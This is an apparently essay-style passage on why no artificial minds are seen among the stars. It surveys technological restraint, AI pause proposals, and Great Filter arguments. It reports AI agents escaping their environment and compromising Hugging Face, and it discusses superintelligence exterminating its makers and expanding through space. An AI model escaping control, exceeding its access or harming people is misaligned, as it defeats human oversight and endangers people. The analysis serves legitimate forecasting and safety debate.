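People have refrained from cloning a human being for much longer. In 1996, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned cloning people, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a child.

The main reasons for not cloning humans were moral disgust and the danger to the child, since most attempts to clone an animal fail. There was also little to gain. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, and a dictator who cloned a great physicist would have to wait decades to find out whether the clone was good at physics.

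In 2015 scientists called for a halt to the use of gene editing to make babies with heritable changes. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it, and a court sent him to prison. The norm largely survived, because making more edited babies would require someone to break it again. A ban on self-replicating probes might not survive its first breach, because the probes would go on copying themselves.

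### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans its 188 parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Many people found the weapons abhorrent, and generals had practical doubts about a weapon that acts slowly and can infect the side that uses it. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what others would condemn. The treaty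 has no verification system, partly because a weapons laboratory is hard to tell from an ordinary one.

Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in 50 years. So states have held back from using these weapons, but the ban on developing them failed from the start. A ban on artificial minds would have to prevent development, which is harder.

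### The AI winters

Governments have twice lost much of their interest in AI. Funding fell in Britain and the United States in the 1970s, after researchers promised more than they could deliver, and again from the late 1980s. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas includes part of the second "AI winter" in a survey of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions.

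The funders stopped out of disappointment rather than fear. But a few researchers kept working on neural networks, which became the basis of today's AI once computers were fast enough. Maas suggests that this approach may have been delayed by decades because early funding and hardware favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write out explicit rules.

In an AI winter, people give up on AI because progress has stalled, so difficulty and abandonment both play a part. To explain why we see no artificial minds among the stars, such a winter would have to be permanent. But computers generally keep getting cheaper while AI is out of fashion, which makes the next attempt easier to fund. The winters on Earth ended within about two decades.

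### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for clearer examples of restraint. An example qualifies if someone expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separately lists the AI winters as an uninvestigated example of people failing to pursue their own interests. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases in detail.

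| Technology | Estimated value given up | Resisted since | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as dimming sunlight to cool the Earth | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 to 2011, depending on the country | Local protests grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
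| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | 1974 | Ethics boards risk blame for approving a trial that goes badly and get little credit for one that goes well |

These sums are large enough to show that people do not automatically build whatever would pay. However, AI Impacts sees a serious weakness in the evidence because much of the benefit would have gone to society as a whole. A company that saved thousands of lives by finishing a vaccine a month early might not have earned much more. AI companies expect to keep far more of the value they create.

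The restraint was also local or incomplete. Italy banned nuclear power while France built reactors. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo for decades, until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

Partial restraint can still help when the harm grows with the amount of technology, as it roughly does with nuclear waste. AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraining AI only as much as nuclear power has been restrained would not be enough. Partial restraint would not be enough for self-replicating probes either.

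Maas wrote that his wider survey holds about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further investigation. For instance, governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Yet nine countries have nuclear weapons today. His longest example of a deliberate ban is the Tokugawa shoguns' ban on firearms in Japan, which he says lasted 250 years. The ban was never complete, and Japan rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853.

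It can be hard to tell why people gave up a technology. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine and dreamed of touring, but poor batteries must have mattered too. He also warns that when a government drops a dangerous project, later observers tend to make the opposite mistake and assume it would never have worked. People also remember weapons more easily if they were built, so the true number of abandoned technologies may be higher than any list suggests.

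Maas argues that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier with other technologies. Some of the abandoned projects needed many years of work before they produced anything useful, or depended on a single institution that could cancel them. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies and countries can develop it.

### Proposals to stop or slow AI

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for "relinquishment" of technologies he considered too dangerous, with AI among his concerns. Most later proposals have been more limited.

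The philosopher Thomas Metzinger is unusual in concentrating on sentience. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on synthetic phenomenology, his term for artificial conscious experience, because he feared that conscious machines might suffer on an enormous scale. The ban would cover research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating machine consciousness, and he wanted to refine it as knowledge improved. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that his case rests on a category error and is unsound as he formulated it.

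No government has adopted the moratorium, and it would be hard to enforce because people disagree about which research is risky. A computational functionalist might think that ordinary work on AI agents could create consciousness. Seth or Tononi would see little risk of that in any program running on conventional chips, so developers who agreed with them could ignore the ban in good conscience.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. They argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. None of the leading laboratories stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company less than four months later.

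The same institute released a stronger statement in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. Under the wording quoted by the conservative group Turning Point USA, the ban would stay in place until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably. The ban could be permanent if scientists never agreed, but most people who sign such a statement need only believe the world is not ready yet.

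By summer 2026 governments and companies were willing to delay particular AI systems, but only briefly, and development continued. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of another. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. It released GPT-6 Astra, a major advance, in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

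By then many of the people building AI wanted a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they stopped together.

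In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The laws he proposes in his November plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. They would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors.

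Anthropic has started with smaller steps. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day waiting period, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long each measure would postpone the full automation of AI research:

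| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model's initial training | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months |

These are uncertain estimates from a model, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported in December that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

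People have debated delaying AI by years, but so far they have delayed it only by weeks, and hardly anyone involved proposes giving it up forever. Maas observes that even longtermists, who worry most about the distant future, have generally thought that people should build advanced AI eventually, once they can do so safely. A disaster that killed many people without ending civilisation could change opinion, and might lead to a much stricter ban on AI than arguments have so far. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and that opponents of deliberate infection trials cite an American study in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated.

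### Whether everything possible gets built

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture gives a reason to think that bans only postpone a technology. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. They need not invent things in a particular order or by a particular method. An important capability will attract new attempts, and several different inventions may be able to supply it.

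Bostrom pointed out that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so hard to obtain that even endless effort would fail, which for artificial minds would be intrinsic difficulty. Or people might be able to obtain it but never do so, while continuing to develop other things, which would be abandonment by choice. A collapse that ended all research would not refute the conjecture, because it applies only if research continues.

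The history of delays gives the conjecture some support. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, in 1733. But this evidence is biased in the conjecture's favour, because we can recognise a delay only after somebody has made the invention, and we may never think of the important inventions that everybody missed.

The conjecture also has no time limit, so it would still be true of a civilisation that banned artificial minds for a billion years and then built them. We would have seen nothing from that civilisation in the meantime.

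### A ban that lasts a million years

If a ban on artificial minds had a 1 per cent chance of lapsing each century, it would last 10,000 years on average, twice as long as states have existed on Earth. Its chance of lasting a million years (10,000 centuries) would be 0.99<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>.

| Chance of lapsing each century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
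|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 | 3 in 10<sup>458</sup> |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 2 in 10<sup>44</sup> |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

For a ban to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of lapsing could be only about 1 in 14,000 each century. No historical record could show that a human ban is that reliable. Even if all of Maas's 160 cases had lasted 50 years without a lapse, they would add up to only 8,000 years of restraint. That would suggest a risk of lapse below about 4 per cent a century, but this upper limit is still some 500 times higher than the risk required.

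A ban that binds many independent parties is especially fragile. If each of the 188 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking it in a century, there would be a 17 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

The figure of 2 in 10<sup>44</sup> depends on the risk staying the same. But a ban might become more secure with age, as people grew up with it and forgot how to do the forbidden work. If the risk was 1 in 100 in the first century, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on, the ban would have about a 1 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

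A lapse might also do no harm. If, nine times out of ten, people restored the ban before anyone finished an artificial mind, a 1 per cent risk of lapsing would become a 0.1 per cent risk of failure, and the chance of lasting a million years would rise to 1 in 22,000. A civilisation would have plenty of time to restore the ban early on, when the work took centuries, but might have only months once it had the designs and the factories.

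### A permanent world authority

A single stable authority could perhaps reduce the risk much further. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making body at the top. Such a body would have no rivals to race against, so it would not face the pressure that *Pacing the Frontier* describes. It could also inspect every laboratory and control the supply of computer chips.

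AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that existing institutions can achieve long pauses without drastic measures, and cites nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials as examples. That may be true for decades, but over a million years the institutions would change many times, and a later government could view artificial minds quite differently.

A world authority would face the same problem, because human rulers die and their successors can reverse their decisions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could avoid this by preserving a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. But a civilisation that used this method to ban advanced AI would already have built it, so it could consistently ban only other people's machines or machines of a particular kind, such as sentient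 ones.

The authority would also have to control interstellar travel. Settlers 100 light-years away would receive its orders a century late, and it would need its own ships or machines to punish disobedience. Letting nobody leave would be safer. A civilisation that did this could remain invisible for a very long time, so a permanent ban is possible in principle. Nothing in human history suggests that such a ban is the usual outcome, and other civilisations within range would have to show similar restraint.

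### What the ban would have to cover

Even if every civilisation obeyed Metzinger's moratorium on artificial sentience and renewed it forever, unconscious probes could still spread through the Galaxy. The ban might also encourage civilisations to build them, because someone who was sure that a machine could not suffer would have one less reason to hesitate before making a billion copies of it.

If Ellery is right that probes need only modest intelligence, a ban on superintelligence would not keep them from spreading either. To stop them, a civilisation would have to ban self-replicating machines in space, which none of these proposals for AI would do.

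## Civilisations that end before or soon after they build AI

A civilisation that never bans artificial minds may still end before it finishes building them. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes that AI ends most civilisations within 200 years of when they start using radio.

### Garrett's 200 years

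Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that each naturally develops AI, then superintelligence, early in its technical history. He therefore rules out from the start the possibility that artificial minds are inherently hard to create. If superintelligence were too hard to build, no civilisation would face the worst of the dangers he describes.

Before superintelligence exists, rival groups may use AI as a weapon, and because it makes decisions so quickly, a conflict could grow into a nuclear war that no one intended. A superintelligence would no longer need the living beings that made it and might treat them as a waste of energy and space. Garrett suggests that it could kill them with an engineered virus. He doubts that merging brains with computers would save them, since bodies need a lot of maintenance and would be of little use to a machine.

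A species with settlements on several planets would be safer. If AI destroyed one settlement, survivors on the others could learn from the mistake, and new systems could be tested in isolation. But Garrett expects AI to arrive before such settlements can sustain themselves. Building AI is mainly a problem of computation, and AI can help improve itself, whereas settlers need energy, better materials, protection from a harsh environment and solutions to medical and political problems. He thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries. He expects other civilisations to develop the two technologies in the same order, which would leave them only 100 to 200 years of radio transmission before they collapse.

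Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in the 1960s to estimate how many civilisations in the Galaxy are transmitting at any one time:

*N* = (*R*<sub>\*</sub> × *f*<sub>p</sub> × *n*<sub>e</sub>) × (*f*<sub>l</sub> × *f*<sub>i</sub> × *f*<sub>t</sub>) × *L*

The first bracket multiplies the number of stars that form each year, the fraction with planets and the number of habitable planets in each system. Garrett estimates this product at about 0.1, or one new habitable planet every ten years. The second bracket multiplies the fractions of those planets on which life begins, becomes intelligent and develops advanced technology. Garrett also uses 0.1 here and calls it optimistic, because biologists often suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. *L* is the number of years for which a civilisation transmits.

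*N* = 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01 × *L*

If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy would hold one or two at a time. Most radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at once, so they would probably miss them.

The silence also fits much longer lifetimes. If Mason and colleagues' limit of one powerful transmitter per 100,000 star systems held across the Galaxy, there could be up to 4 million transmitters. Garrett's other figures would give that many only if civilisations transmitted for 400 million years. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) makes the stricter assumption that at most one civilisation exists at a time. It also assumes that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, each producing one technological civilisation in 5 billion years. A new civilisation then appears every 5,000 years on average,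 so lifetimes must be below about 5,000 years. The paper adds that two civilisations alive at once could easily miss each other unless they lasted around 100,000 years. Garrett's figure of under 200 years therefore comes from his expectations about AI, not from astronomical observations.

### Fifty million failures

The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations that exist at the same time. Tipler's argument depends instead on how many have ever existed, because a wave of self-replicating probes could have come from a civilisation that died out long ago. Garrett's figures imply one new civilisation per century, so if they began to appear 5 billion years ago, there have been about 50 million. For there to be an even chance that none launched a successful wave, each civilisation's chance of doing so must have been only about 1 in 70 million.

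A civilisation's early end does not explain the absence of artificial minds if its machines survive it. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that the lifespan of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilisations, but that the activities of any machines that replaced them should also show up in searches. Garrett accepts that such machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. He treats their absence as further evidence that something stops civilisations within a few centuries, but whatever it is would have to stop the machines too.

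His argument combines two different endings. If a civilisation collapses in a nuclear war fought with early AI, before it has finished building an artificial mind, that counts as abandonment. If a superintelligence releases a virus that kills the civilisation, the artificial mind has already been built. This second ending is neither abandonment nor intrinsic difficulty, and it leaves behind the kind of machine whose absence we are trying to explain.

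### AI as a second species

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, focuses on AI that destroys its makers, partly after ruling out other threats. He cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. He thinks climate change is slow enough for people to respond, and that nuclear weapons are hard to make and we have already survived them. AI spreads much more easily, and even its developers don't fully understand it.

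The argument about nuclear weapons is weak because any civilisation able to look back on its nuclear age must have survived it. Bailey himself warns of this selection effect when he discusses asteroid impacts.

His positive case is that advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species. The Neanderthals were the last such species to share the planet with our ancestors, and they disappeared. He uses two of Bostrom's ideas to explain why AI might not be friendlier. A mind at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a cleverer machine might not share ours. And whatever its goal, it would usually benefit from protecting itself, improving itself and gathering resources, which could bring it into conflict with people.

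But a machine that seeks resources also has a reason to leave its planet. Bailey therefore suggests that the Great Filter might be a hostile AI "now moving through the cosmos", destroying any living competitors that reveal themselves. This could explain the lack of living civilisations, but he would then have to explain why nobody has seen the machines.

### Why killer machines should be visible

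Robin Hanson argued that whatever disaster may lie ahead of us can't be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible". The forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI) quotes him and argues that anyone who thinks most civilisations fail at a stage still ahead of us should doubt that expanding AI destroys them. By the same reasoning, people who are sure that expanding AI is the main danger should conclude that very few civilisations ever get as far as we have.

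Katja Grace argues in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that an AI that took over everything within reach would spread visibly through space. The planet that produced it would therefore have passed the whole Great Filter, even if everyone who lived there were dead. If this had happened before in our part of the universe, machines would already have transformed it.

Grace infers that such an AI is less likely to arise on Earth than we would otherwise think, especially under SIA, because we would have to be the first civilisation in our region to get this far. Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. SSA counts against an AI takeover if the class includes AIs, for much the same reason as in Pereira's argument, but favours a takeover if the class excludes them, because a takeover would keep the number of humans small.

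None of this shows that AI is safe. The objection applies only to AI that expands, and it depends on other civilisations having existed. If we are the first in the Galaxy, there would be no earlier AI for us to see, and our own could still destroy us and then spread.

Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* discuss a possible answer to the objection, that the machines may travel almost as fast as light. At 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, a wave of them would cross the Galaxy in about 100 years more than light takes. Nobody in its path would have more than a century's warning, so nearly everyone still alive to look would see an empty sky. Another commenter replies that if such waves were common, they would have filled most of the available space long ago, and most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. This answer also assumes that civilisations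 succeed in building AI, so it does not support the view that AI is hard to create or the view that civilisations give up first.

### Whether the machines die too

AI that destroys its makers could still explain the silence if it never lasted long or never left home. War might destroy both the AI and its makers. The nuclear war Garrett describes probably would, because early AI depends on people for electricity and spare parts. Once machines had their own mines and factories, a war would have to destroy enough of them to prevent any recovery. If 50 million civilisations fought such wars and the machines survived one war in a thousand, 50,000 groups of machines would have survived.

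These survivors would not need a large economy to start spreading. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. A large power station generates that much in about half a day, though launching the probe would take more energy because no engine is perfectly efficient.

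The machines might also fail without their makers. A single laboratory could produce a deadly virus, but replacing a worn-out computer chip takes mines, power stations and some of the most complicated factories ever built. For a time, then, an AI might be able to kill everyone before it could maintain itself. One commenter on Walton's post, discussed below, imagines an AI that can outfight its makers but still makes things up in unfamiliar situations, as language models do, and later destroys itself by mistake. This seems possible, but an AI that planned well and wanted to survive would wait until it controlled the factories. The machines would therefore die out every time only if AIs were always reckless or killed their makers by accident. Even then, artificial minds would have existed, if only for a few years.

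Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, describes a gentler version in which intelligent species die out because they have too few children. In his model, if women have 1.35 children each in the long run, about 10,000 people remain in 3000. With 0.6 children each, the population falls to that number in 2434. Dougan expects machines to remain unconscious tools that stop working when the last person dies. He infers that machines will never become conscious, since otherwise we would see conscious machines colonising the universe.

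But an unconscious probe could keep copying itself long after its makers were dead, and even Dougan's faster decline leaves four centuries to launch one. The decline might also reverse, because any group that kept having large families, generation after generation, would eventually make up most of the population.

The remaining possibility is that the AI does not want to expand. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that machines need not be aggressive or expansionist, because natural selection did not produce them. Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, disagrees in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. Machines that copied themselves would sometimes make errors, and copies light-years apart could not keep one another identical. Versions better at spreading would become more common, as they do among living things. This argument applies only to machines that have started to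 spread, but Walton also finds it contrived that an AI would exterminate its makers and then stay at home forever. If it killed them for resources or for its own safety, it would have similar reasons to expand into space.

Walton concludes that either runaway AI destroys itself along with its makers, or we are the first civilisation in the Galaxy to come close to building it. He prefers the second explanation, which he calls "Rare AI", because he thinks research on the Earth and other planets increasingly shows that our world is unusual.

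### Whether collapse can always come first

Destruction by AI explains so little of the silence that collapse can account for it only if civilisations end before their machines can manage without them. On Earth, electronic computers and nuclear weapons both appeared in the 1940s. In the 80 or so years since, people have avoided destroying themselves and have built AI that can do a day's skilled programming. It cannot yet run mines and factories without us, so our civilisation could still collapse before it can.

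Garrett compares the progress of AI with that of human settlements in space, but settlements matter mainly for whether living beings survive. Explaining the silence depends instead on how soon machines can support themselves, which they can do without farms or hospitals. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* reports that SpaceX presented a data-centre satellite in June 2026, ahead of an application to launch up to a million of them. The paper treats these plans as commercial ambitions that may not succeed, but they suggest that AI and industry in space could develop together.

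Suppose every civilisation runs the same risk of permanent collapse each year, from its first computers until its machines can support themselves. The table shows how high that risk must be for only one civilisation, on average, to survive this period. Garrett's figures imply the 50 million civilisations in the top row, and Hart used 10,000.

| Civilisations so far | Risk per year if the interval is 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
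|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 0.92% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.23% | 0.02% |

Natural disasters are far too rare to produce such risks. At Bailey's upper limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, they would end fewer than 1 per cent of civilisations in a century. Bostrom, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Great Filter*, adds that some civilisations would always be lucky enough to escape random disasters. He thinks dangers from technological discoveries are better candidates.

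If the interval is only a century, even pessimistic assumptions about technology do not make collapse common enough to explain the absence of artificial minds. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated ten possible futures for human civilisation over 1,000 years. In the model, a civilisation collapses when it uses up its resources or suffers a random disaster, then recovers after a delay. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in all 200 runs, but only two did so within about 200 years on average. The highest risk of a random disaster was 0.5 per cent a year, at which 61 per cent of civilisations would get through a century without one. These numbers are the researchers' assumptions, not measurements.

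The collapses in this model are also temporary. In the seven futures that always collapsed, civilisation typically began to recover after 40 to 100 years. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson counts a disaster as a delay rather than a filter if it leaves enough life for an advanced species to evolve again within 1.5 billion years.

A civilisation might not get a good second chance, however, if it used up its best resources the first time. In "Living with the Land", one future in Blanco and colleagues' model, a civilisation is active for 240 years before its first collapse. After each collapse, it loses four fifths of its technology and recovers only a tenth of its original resources, which last another 24 years. It would probably never finish building AI after the first collapse. But its first 240 years are about three times as long as people took to get from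 the first electronic computers to today's AI.

Collapse would be more reliable if work on AI caused it. Walton notes that a civilisation is most closely connected, and perhaps most vulnerable, just before it leaves its planet. But a collapse caused by AI has to happen after AI becomes dangerous and before AI can support itself. If that period lasted 20 years, the risk would have to be about 59 per cent a year for only one of 50 million civilisations to get through. Garrett's war also requires rival groups, so it would not threaten a civilisation that had united under one government before it built AI.

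Earth's history may be a misleading guide to how long civilisations take to build AI. Suppose half of all civilisations need 80 years to get from computers to capable AI and half need 800, and each has a 1 per cent risk of collapse every year. About 45 per cent of the fast ones would succeed, but only 0.03 per cent of the slow ones. Nearly every civilisation that reached capable AI would therefore have done so in a short time like ours, even though half of all civilisations were slow. But collapse would still not explain why we see no artificial minds, because more than a fifth of all civilisations would succeed. Fast ones would have to be extremely rare for collapse to stop nearly all civilisations.

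Collapse before a civilisation builds AI is a much more plausible explanation if there have been few civilisations. If there were only ten, a 2.3 per cent annual risk of collapse over a century would leave one on average. That risk is high, but not absurd for a species with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. However, collapse would then account only for the last factor of ten, and something else must first have reduced Garrett's 50 million civilisations to ten, a factor of 5 million.

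## Explanations that need neither difficulty nor abandonment

Biological obstacles may have left only ten civilisations, or one, instead of Garrett's 50 million, before anyone tried to build an artificial mind. Or many civilisations may have built artificial minds that we haven't noticed.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Garrett reached his figure by putting a single best guess for each unknown into the Drake equation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this practice creates the paradox. Using a single number for the fraction of planets on which life begins treats that fraction as known exactly, although it is uncertain by many factors of ten.

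Suppose the Galaxy is equally likely to have 200 civilisations or none. The average is 100, but finding none would not be surprising.

The paper's example is an imaginary galaxy of 100 billion stars. A civilisation arises around a star only if nine things go right, and the chance of each lies anywhere between zero and 20 per cent, with no value more likely than another. The best guess for each is 10 per cent. Multiplying the nine guesses gives one in a billion, so the galaxy should have about 100 civilisations, and its chance of having none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Anyone who trusted this calculation would find an empty sky very puzzling.

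Sandberg and his co-authors then had a computer repeatedly pick a random value for each of the nine chances from within its range. This time 21 per cent of the galaxies were empty. The average was still 100 civilisations per galaxy, but a minority of crowded galaxies contained most of the civilisations, and a typical galaxy had only about nine. A few low values are enough to empty a galaxy. If three of the nine chances were 1 per cent instead of 10, the expected number of civilisations would fall from 100 to 0.1.

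Published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues broke these estimates into their factors, picked a published value for each factor at random, and multiplied them. The average was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30 per cent of the combinations gave fewer than one. Even researchers who expect other civilisations to exist therefore disagree enough to imply roughly a one-in-three chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

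### How uncertain the origin of life is

For their main estimate, Sandberg and colleagues judged the uncertainty of each factor themselves. Astronomers know fairly well how fast stars form and how many have planets. The origin of life is far more uncertain, because it depends on three things that nobody has measured:

- how long a young planet offers the right conditions, which is uncertain by about three factors of ten;
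- how much suitable material it has, which is uncertain by at least 20, since the chemistry might work only in a thin film near a source of heat;
- how often that material turns into something alive, which is more uncertain still, because the number of ways to arrange a large molecule grows exponentially with its size.

They put the total uncertainty at 200 factors of ten or more. They represented it with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet and with a standard deviation of 50 factors of ten. The centre is a high estimate of how often life starts, but the curve is so wide that it gives a 42 per cent chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in 10 billion.

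With this curve and narrower ranges for everything else, the average is 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy and the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. These figures don't yet take account of the empty sky. The table shows how they change when different kinds of evidence are added.

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
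|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide use of starlight in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row makes the strongest assumption, because the paper's formula for it assumes that every detectable civilisation goes on to settle the Galaxy. This already excludes most forms of difficulty and abandonment. If civilisations usually stay at home, the absence of settlers is much weaker evidence about whether anyone else exists.

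When Sandberg and colleagues account for the absence of alien settlers, their median estimate of the fraction of planets with life falls from 0.64 to 3 in 10<sup>38</sup>, while their median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime stays at about a million years. Nearly all of the change falls on the fraction of planets with life because it is the most uncertain factor. They conclude that the silence mainly suggests that life is rare, and is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out or that travel between the stars is impossible.

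That conclusion depends partly on their assumption that at least one intelligent species in 100 becomes detectable, which means that difficulty and abandonment together could stop no more than 99 in 100. They concede that the result could change if this fraction were radically uncertain. A claim that only one civilisation in 10<sup>30</sup> could build a working self-replicating probe would challenge the assumption in this way, but progress in AI on Earth makes such an extreme figure hard to defend.

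A second origin of life, on Mars or in a laboratory, would rule out most of the low estimates of how often life begins. Until someone finds one, the rarity of life could by itself explain why we see no artificial minds. If we are alone in the observable universe, the sky would look the same whether artificial minds are easy or impossible to create, and whether civilisations tend to build them or hold back.

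### Waves from other galaxies

Even if we are the only civilisation in the Milky Way, machines could still arrive from another galaxy, because probes that can cross one galaxy might go on to the next. On the initial figures above, there is a 14 per cent chance that our Galaxy has no other civilisation but the observable universe does.

Kipping's model shows how rare such waves of probes must be if the universe is not to be full of them. In its simplest form, for a universe that does not expand, the share of galaxies taken over is

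*f* = 1 − e<sup>−*X*</sup>, where *X* = *λT* + (π/3) × *nλu*<sup>3</sup>*T*<sup>4</sup>

Here *λ* is the number of waves an average galaxy launches per billion years, *T* is the time since the first could have started, *n* is the number of galaxies per unit volume, and *u* is the speed of the waves. *X* is the average number of waves that would have reached a galaxy by now, and e<sup>−*X*</sup> is the chance that none has. The first part of *X* is the average number launched inside the galaxy, and the second is the average number arriving from elsewhere.

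Such a small number of launches is enough because the number of arrivals grows with the fourth power of the time available. A wave that set out a billion years ago can have reached us only if it started within the distance it covers in that time. One that set out 2 billion years ago could have started twice as far away, within a volume that is eight times as large and holds eight times as many galaxies. Doubling the time also doubles the range of possible starting dates, so 16 times as many waves arrive from other galaxies.

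The simple formula shows that about one launch per 350,000 galaxies would fill half the universe, if galaxies were always spaced as they are today and the waves travelled at a tenth of the speed of light for 9.3 billion years. Kipping's full version includes cosmic expansion and lowers this to one per million, because galaxies were closer together when the first waves set out. He told Universe Today that he had expected expansion to cut most galaxies off from one another, and was surprised that it didn't.

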